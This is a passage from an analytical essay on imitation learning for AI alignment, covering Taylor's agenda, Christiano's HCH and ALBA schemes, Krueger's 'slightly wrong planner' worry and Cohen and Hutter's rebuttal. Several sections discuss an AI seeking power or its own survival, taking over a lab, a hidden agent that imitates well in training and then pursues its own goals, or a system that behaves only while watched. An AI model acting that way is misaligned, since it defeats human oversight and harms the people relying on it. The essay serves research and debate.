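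Much of what current models can do also comes from training other than imitation. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pointed out that a model's loss on text prediction, which is its log score with the sign reversed, does not reflect the reinforcement learning that teaches it to solve science problems and write code. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that at a fixed level of predictive skill, open models still improve about half as fast as the best open models do overall. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, considered prediction more important and argued that the other methods mostly harness intelligence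 that comes from it. Even on that view, the prediction draws on text by a great many people. Models now solve open problems in mathematics without having been trained to copy any one topologist.

### What the agenda took from earlier work

Much of section 2.2 matches Taylor's earlier page on Arbital. Both include the question-and-answer task, two candidate methods (adversarial training and variational autoencoders), and the worry that a distinguisher may miss things. On the Arbital page, Taylor doubts that an efficient imitator can always show that it gave the human's answer high probability. The corresponding point in the agenda is the limit to reversible algorithms. The cat pictures with hidden messages also appear in both, though in the agenda they are in the section on overseeing AI systems.

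Direct evidence supports part of this connection. The third problem in MIRI's May announcement has the same title as Taylor's Arbital page, and its description repeats the complaint that an imitator need only match what its adversary can detect. The agenda cites a 2013 paper that Taylor wrote with Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman for the limit to reversible algorithms. It also credits conversations with Christiano for some of its topics, and Taylor refers listeners to *Mimicry and meeting halfway* in her talk.

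The link to selective metrics is only a resemblance, since Section 2.2 does not mention them or cite Taylor's page about them. The section warns that inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that people are pursuing a reward, may not scale safely because people are often "irrational, ill-informed, incompetent, and immoral". This is close to Taylor's worry about imitating someone through a bad model of them. Taylor is an author of both passages, but no citation connects them.

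### Why work on the agenda stalled

In a 2017 personal statement, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (AAMLS abbreviates the agenda's title), Taylor explained the lack of progress. Only ambiguity identification had led to concrete ideas, and Taylor now thought that line of work was probably a dead end. The researchers understood many of the other problems slightly better than before, but still only vaguely.

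The main reason Taylor gave was that the problems were difficult. Most problems on the list seemed important and "plausibly solveable". The case for each was typically that a flawed method existed and that there was some vague reason to expect a better one, such as humans solving the problem differently. Taylor contrasted this with MIRI's older research on the foundations of reasoning, where researchers had started with a strong intuition that a solution existed and had made more progress.

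Taylor preferred theory to experiment, but the agenda's problems turned out to be poorly suited to pure theory because nobody had a clear mathematical standard for recognizing a solution. Taylor's example was the problem of giving a system goals about the real world instead of about its sensors. Taylor did not single out imitation, so the account is not evidence that imitation in particular had failed. But the diagnosis fits section 2.2, where the goal is "some sort of statistical guarantee" of good answers and neither the guarantee nor a good answer is defined.

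Taylor had also spent most of the time on other things, despite officially leading the project, and thought this was mostly the right choice. Around September 2016, Taylor worked on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. In November and December, Taylor worked on understanding why Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed.

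## Christiano's proposals and the safety of accurate imitators

A perfect imitator of one person is no more capable than that person. Christiano hoped to overcome this limit by combining many imitations of a sensible human into one system, which could do far more than the human while each part still acted on the human's judgement. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed, describes the goal as an assistant that only tries to help its operators and can still compete with AI systems that don't.

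### HCH and ALBA

The idealized form of this is HCH, or "Humans Consulting HCH", a name Christiano introduced in January 2016 for a process he had already discussed in many variants. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), he imagined a human named Hugh with a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if Hugh had the machine. Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano thought this was the best way he knew to specify a human's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he admitted it had plenty of problems.

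Suppose Hugh wants to prove a theorem. He can't prove it directly, but he sees that it follows from three smaller results, so he asks the machine about each. The copy that gets the first one splits it again, and eventually some copies receive pieces they can prove unaided. Each copy passes its proof back to whoever asked for it, until Hugh has what he needs to prove the theorem. This works only if the questions keep getting smaller. If Hugh passes on a question unchanged, every copy does the same, and the question never gets answered.

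A commenter suggested that the machine might return an answer so persuasive that anyone who reads it passes on the same answer. That would satisfy the definition, because Hugh would give that answer if he had such a machine. Christiano agreed that the definition can allow several solutions and that ruling out the bad ones would take work.

The same commenter asked what HCH could achieve with ten levels if everyone has a day to think and can ask ten questions. If Hugh at the top counts as the first level, that is about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that a slightly stronger version could get from no calculus to general relativity, but said most people were less optimistic. The commenter doubted it, since one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

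Nobody can build a perfect copy of Hugh, so Christiano also defined a version of HCH that uses a real prediction algorithm, P. HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what the human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. It will generally predict HCH less well than P would if asked to predict HCH's output directly, but it is easier to build, because P only ever has to predict one human's answer. HCHᴾ can't be more capable than P, and Christiano suspected it would be less capable. A more guarded human makes the system weaker but more likely to reflect the human's interests, and he didn't know whether a prudent person could make it both capable and likely to reflect those interests.

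ALBA was his plan for training a strong system in stages:

1. Start with a weak system that the operators trust, such as an imitator of one person.
2. Let the person work slowly with many copies of it, so that the group makes better decisions than any one copy. This is capability amplification.
3. Train a faster successor, with the group's judgements as the standard.
4. Use the successor as the new starting system and repeat.

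Christiano had described the basic step in Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, where a weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee one slightly smarter than itself. A prediction of what the human would say can serve as the overseer's rating. The overseer can be slow because it reviews only a few decisions. If the smarter agent makes one decision a second and each review takes a day, one overseer can check one decision in 86,400.

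The plan also needs informed oversight and red teams. Informed oversight means giving the overseer enough information about how the successor works to judge it properly. Red teams search for situations where the successor would behave badly.

### Building HCH from untrusted predictors

In late 2016 Taylor asked how well a real AI system could predict HCH. The human's true distribution of answers to a question *x* is *H*(*x*), and the system's prediction of it is *Ĥ*(*x*). Taylor wanted to know how accurate *Ĥ* could be for one question, and what happens when a single computation uses thousands of such predictions.

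To answer a question, Taylor's system uses a set of untrusted prediction programs, called experts. Each expert predicts how the human would answer every question. The system uses "knows what it knows" learning, so it asks the human whenever the credible experts disagree too much. If one expert is right about the human, then with high probability every prediction the system makes is within ε of that expert's. With *K* experts, the system must ask roughly *K*/ε² questions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a hundred experts and an ε of 0.01, that is on the order of a million questions.

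Taylor called the assumptions "pretty sketchy" and later added a note with further doubts. No program with limited computing power can predict as well as possible on everything. A hostile expert might concentrate its computing on the questions that determine which experts survive, and so eliminate experts that predict better on other questions.

Combining the predictions is harder still. Taylor's example has two questions, *a* and *b*. The human answers 0 to one and 1 to the other, but the AI can't tell which is which, so its best prediction for each is even odds. The human's answers add up to 1, but if the AI draws each answer separately from its predictions, the sum is 0 a quarter of the time and 2 another quarter. With ten such pairs, the true total is always 10, but separate draws give 10 only about 18% of the time.

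An expert with the right beliefs would know that the two answers are linked. Another expert might treat them as unrelated, and asking only one question wouldn't reveal the mistake, because both experts give even odds on each answer. Asking the human both questions would reveal it. But a large computation may depend on links among thousands of answers, and testing that many together would be impractical. Taylor had "basically given up" on using untrusted experts to predict large computations of this kind.

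Even without such links, small errors add up. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 can be wrong without anyone noticing. A computation that makes 10,000 calls to the predictor can then contain about 10 wrong answers. If these fall at random, most will probably affect only minor sub-questions, but a hostile predictor might put one in the final call, which combines the other answers.

Taylor suggested asking each question several times and taking a majority vote. If each call independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of error, a majority of three calls will be wrong only about 3 times in a million. Voting helps a great deal if the ε guarantee holds separately for every question, but it does nothing if a hostile predictor can give the same wrong answer to an important question all three times.

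To handle rare, disastrous answers, Christiano also proposed that the system take the lowest probability any credible expert assigns to each possible answer, then rescale these probabilities to add up to 1. If three experts put the chance that the human would sabotage the computation at 0, 0.2% and 1%, the system uses 0.

Taylor still thought that a large computation built from *Ĥ* would be useful, even if it predicted HCH badly. It would resemble a collaboration among clones of one person with slightly different personalities. If the AI assigns a 60% probability to Bob's favourite colour being blue and 40% to it being green, two clones of Bob will disagree about it 48% of the time. Such disagreements would rarely stop them from working together. Christiano told Taylor that he was optimistic about this version but pessimistic about predictions of HCH that try to account for the links between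 answers.

### Learning and reasoning

In January 2017 Taylor was still somewhat optimistic about Christiano's approach of taking "messy" AI techniques such as deep learning and directing them towards human values. One open question that seemed particularly important was whether a system can learn rules of reasoning that keep working on problems without quick feedback. Taylor counted a task as a learning problem if people could score an answer with less than about two weeks of labour. Many questions that someone might want to ask HCH, such as what makes a society just, are not learning problems in this sense.

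By July Taylor was no longer employed at MIRI, and was more critical in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* (2017). Taylor's main objection was that ALBA can align systems that work by learning, but not ones that depend on forms of thought that are hard to learn, such as search and logic. ALBA could handle object recognition, because people can tell a system when it has mislabelled a photograph. People can also comment on a philosophical argument, but to do so they need their own way of reasoning, which isn't fully explained by the feedback they received in the past. If someone built a powerful AI by copying the organization of the brain, or by running natural selection in one huge simulated world, ALBA might have no way to produce an equally powerful aligned version.

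Christiano had already acknowledged this limit. He replied that learning was the dominant part of powerful AI and posed much harder safety problems than the other techniques under discussion. He also got stuck on learning when he tried to analyse the alternatives, including evolution and brain-inspired designs. He later wrote that search and planning could fit into ALBA straightforwardly, though a participant complained that the extension wasn't obvious to anyone else.

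Taylor also thought ALBA's main parts were hard to analyse formally. Showing that amplification works would require modelling humans as reasoners with limited computing power, and no existing model of such reasoners explained why something like HCH should succeed. Informed oversight has the same problem, and analysing red teams requires comparing their abilities with those of the system they attack. Taylor attributed much of the difficulty to a mismatch between the systems ALBA aligns, which learn, and the humans inside the scheme, who deliberate.

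Christiano thought all three parts could be analysed using more general ideas, such as how strongly a system optimizes, without a detailed theory of limited reasoners. He aimed for an argument that amplification works, based on plausible empirical assumptions with very good evidence behind them, and didn't expect a formal proof. Taylor objected that ALBA rested on plausibility arguments, which seldom help a researcher decide what to do next. Christiano answered that he had strong intuitions that the approach was workable, and that he would learn something substantial even if it failed. They largely agreed on the facts and differed mostly on how much an unproved but plausible step is worth.

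A commenter beneath *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* raised an objection more directly about imitation. Christiano's scheme copies short stretches of human thought, perhaps ten minutes or a day, and passes written messages between them. But when people learn something or hear an argument, their minds change in ways they can't fully write down. If the scheme discards those changes every ten minutes, it may never reproduce what a person would work out in a year. This is the same difficulty as in the calculus problem, where adding more copies won't help if none of them can pass on what a student gains from weeks of practice.

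The discussion also covered whether anyone could trust reasoning that includes an opaque part, such as a machine-learned imitation of a human. Christiano compared such a part to a toaster, which he would use without understanding how its designer thought and without worrying that it had corrupted his reasoning. The reply was that people have plenty of evidence about toasters, and nobody around them is clever enough to exploit a subtle flaw in one. People would need much stronger assurances about an imitator surrounded by superintelligent AI systems.

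### Krueger's slightly wrong planner

David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) argues that even a very accurate imitator might be dangerous. People make many decisions by planning, so a system that imitates those decisions well has probably learned something like the planning process behind them, though probably not exactly the right one. A slightly wrong planner might pursue money, power or its own survival, because these are useful for almost any goal.

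In Krueger's example, a human plans only a limited time ahead, and an imitator learns the planning without the limit. A hypothetical shopkeeper who looks 30 days ahead can earn 10 a day starting now, or spend 40 days building up the business and then earn 100 a day. The slower plan earns nothing in the first 30 days, so the shopkeeper never chooses it. An imitator that looks a year ahead expects 32,500 from the slower plan and 3,650 from the other. If the training data include only choices that pay off within a month, both planners make the same choices, so no score can distinguish them.

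Krueger was quite uncertain how much this mattered, because the errors might be harmless and designers might be able to rule out planning-like models altogether. Krueger later clarified that the worry was superhuman planning, which may be simpler to describe than human planning.

Taylor replied beneath the post that the human accepts correction and would not, for example, take over the AI lab by force. If an imitator did so, a distinguisher wouldn't have to be very smart to notice the difference. Detecting a subtler plan would require a distinguisher that can see the imitator's internal states. Taylor argued that such a distinguisher should be able to spot the plan if it is at least as capable as the imitator, because recognizing a plan as bad is no harder than inventing it.

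Krueger didn't expect anyone to have such a distinguisher in time, and was asking what would happen if people tried to build imitators in the coming decades. Taylor's own work somewhat supports this doubt, since in 2016 Taylor had struggled to give a distinguisher access to the imitator's internal states without making the distinguisher's task trivial. The reply is most convincing for crude takeovers, which any observer would recognize.

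### Cohen and Hutter's defence

Cohen and Hutter argue in *AI Magazine* that the danger is very unlikely. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had it. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation. Training pushes the system towards being indistinguishable from a human, so they want anyone who describes how it could end in catastrophe to justify every step.

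Against Krueger, they point out that a predictor has to account for all its training data, and a model that expected human behaviour in most situations but perfect planning in a few would be oddly cumbersome. Designers couldn't create the problem by collecting only perfectly planned actions either, because people can't recognize which actions those are. Even people who spend hours on the wording of a paper don't first take over the world to make sure the paper succeeds.

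Real shopkeepers constantly pass up long-term gains, and an imitator with the wrong planning horizon scores worse each time. If it gives the shopkeeper's actual choice a probability of 1%, its log score for that choice is −4.6. With broad enough data, training should correct the horizon. But the data must include choices where planners with the right and wrong horizons would act differently. This argument is weaker for opportunities that no human has had, and a very capable system is most likely to encounter them.

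Christiano's 2016 argument concerns a predictor that considers every possible explanation of its data and gives more weight to simpler ones. Some explanations describe other universes containing intelligent beings. Those beings might guess that someone is using their universe to make predictions, and broadcast data that match ours to gain the predictor's trust. At a crucial moment, they would send a wrong prediction that serves their own interests. Christiano thought this was possible rather than likely for the AI systems people will actually build.

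Cohen and Hutter reply that a simpler explanation is always available. The beings have to choose which worlds to imitate, presumably important ones that they can exploit. The simpler explanation leaves out the beings and has the data come from an important, exploitable world picked at random. Christiano had started from the point that specifying where in the world the data come from takes a lot of information, which seemed to leave room for a shorter explanation. But the beings have to pick the right place too, so both explanations need the same information.

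Such a predictor halves an explanation's starting weight for each extra bit in its description. If it takes 30 more bits to describe the beings and their scheme than to describe the choice of worlds directly, the beings start with about a billionth of the weight. But if it is hard to define directly which worlds matter, and the beings would work that out for themselves, their description could be the one that is 30 bits shorter. Cohen and Hutter think this unlikely, because intelligent beings wouldn't necessarily bother with a scheme that takes so many resources and is impossible to verify. They add that if the beings were the simpler explanation, people should believe the same thing about their own lives.

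Cohen and Hutter also address planners inside the imitator. Christiano had noted years earlier that a good predictor might run a planning algorithm to predict what a person will do. They argue that such an algorithm only outputs a plan. An imitator can predict which emails a person would send to buy a factory without anything inside it sending them.

A harder case is a hidden agent that imitates well during training so that it can act on its own goals later. They answer that during training such an agent could only approve the work of the part that imitates humans, and "a rock could do that". Further training should therefore replace it with something simpler. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, since it depends on how engineers design the network.

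Two commenters on the EA Forum disputed the case when Cohen and Hutter's preprint appeared there. One, Matthew, agreed with the conclusion but not the reasoning, arguing that humans have never taken total control because none of them could, which is little evidence of what they would do with the power. Matthew expected imitators to be safe mainly because they wouldn't become that powerful. The other, Geoffrey, pointed out that some people do want mass death and that somebody could train a system to imitate them. A defender of the paper answered that such groups won't be able to afford the most capable models.

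Matthew's objection is more serious for Christiano's schemes than for a single imitator, because HCH and ALBA are meant to give imitated humans abilities that no human has had. A person who is harmless with a laptop might not be harmless in charge of a billion copies, and no record of their ordinary behaviour can show whether they would be. Cohen and Hutter also limit their conclusion to imitation. They want regulators to restrict agents that plan over the long term and to exempt imitation learners from the strictest rules. Since developers now add reinforcement learning to imitation, their conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to the leading models.

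### Copying particular people

Some recent proposals return to the idea of copying one trusted person. Designers would train a system until nobody could tell it apart from that person, then let fast copies of it work on hard problems. This would substitute for uploading, the hypothetical copying of a brain into a computer, and take fewer resources. Even supporters accept that imitation learning isn't accurate enough for this yet.

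Better data may not be enough, because people keep learning. A scientist who spends ten years on a problem will learn things that nobody knew at the start, so training data collected today contain no examples of how the scientist will think in year ten. Similarly, if nobody had ever played Go, no amount of imitation would produce a good Go player, whereas DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered the game by playing against itself.

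It is also hard to know when the copy is good enough. An interview may be a reasonable test for a bank teller if the applicants come from a local college, but it is nearly useless if the job was also advertised on a forum for brilliant con artists, because they will pass too. Similarly, a training method that could produce something much smarter than the person might produce a system that imitates the person only while people are watching. Cohen and Hutter answer that training for imitation alone creates no pressure for a system to develop this way. Reinforcement learning might supply the years of learning that the copy lacks, but then their answer would no longer apply.
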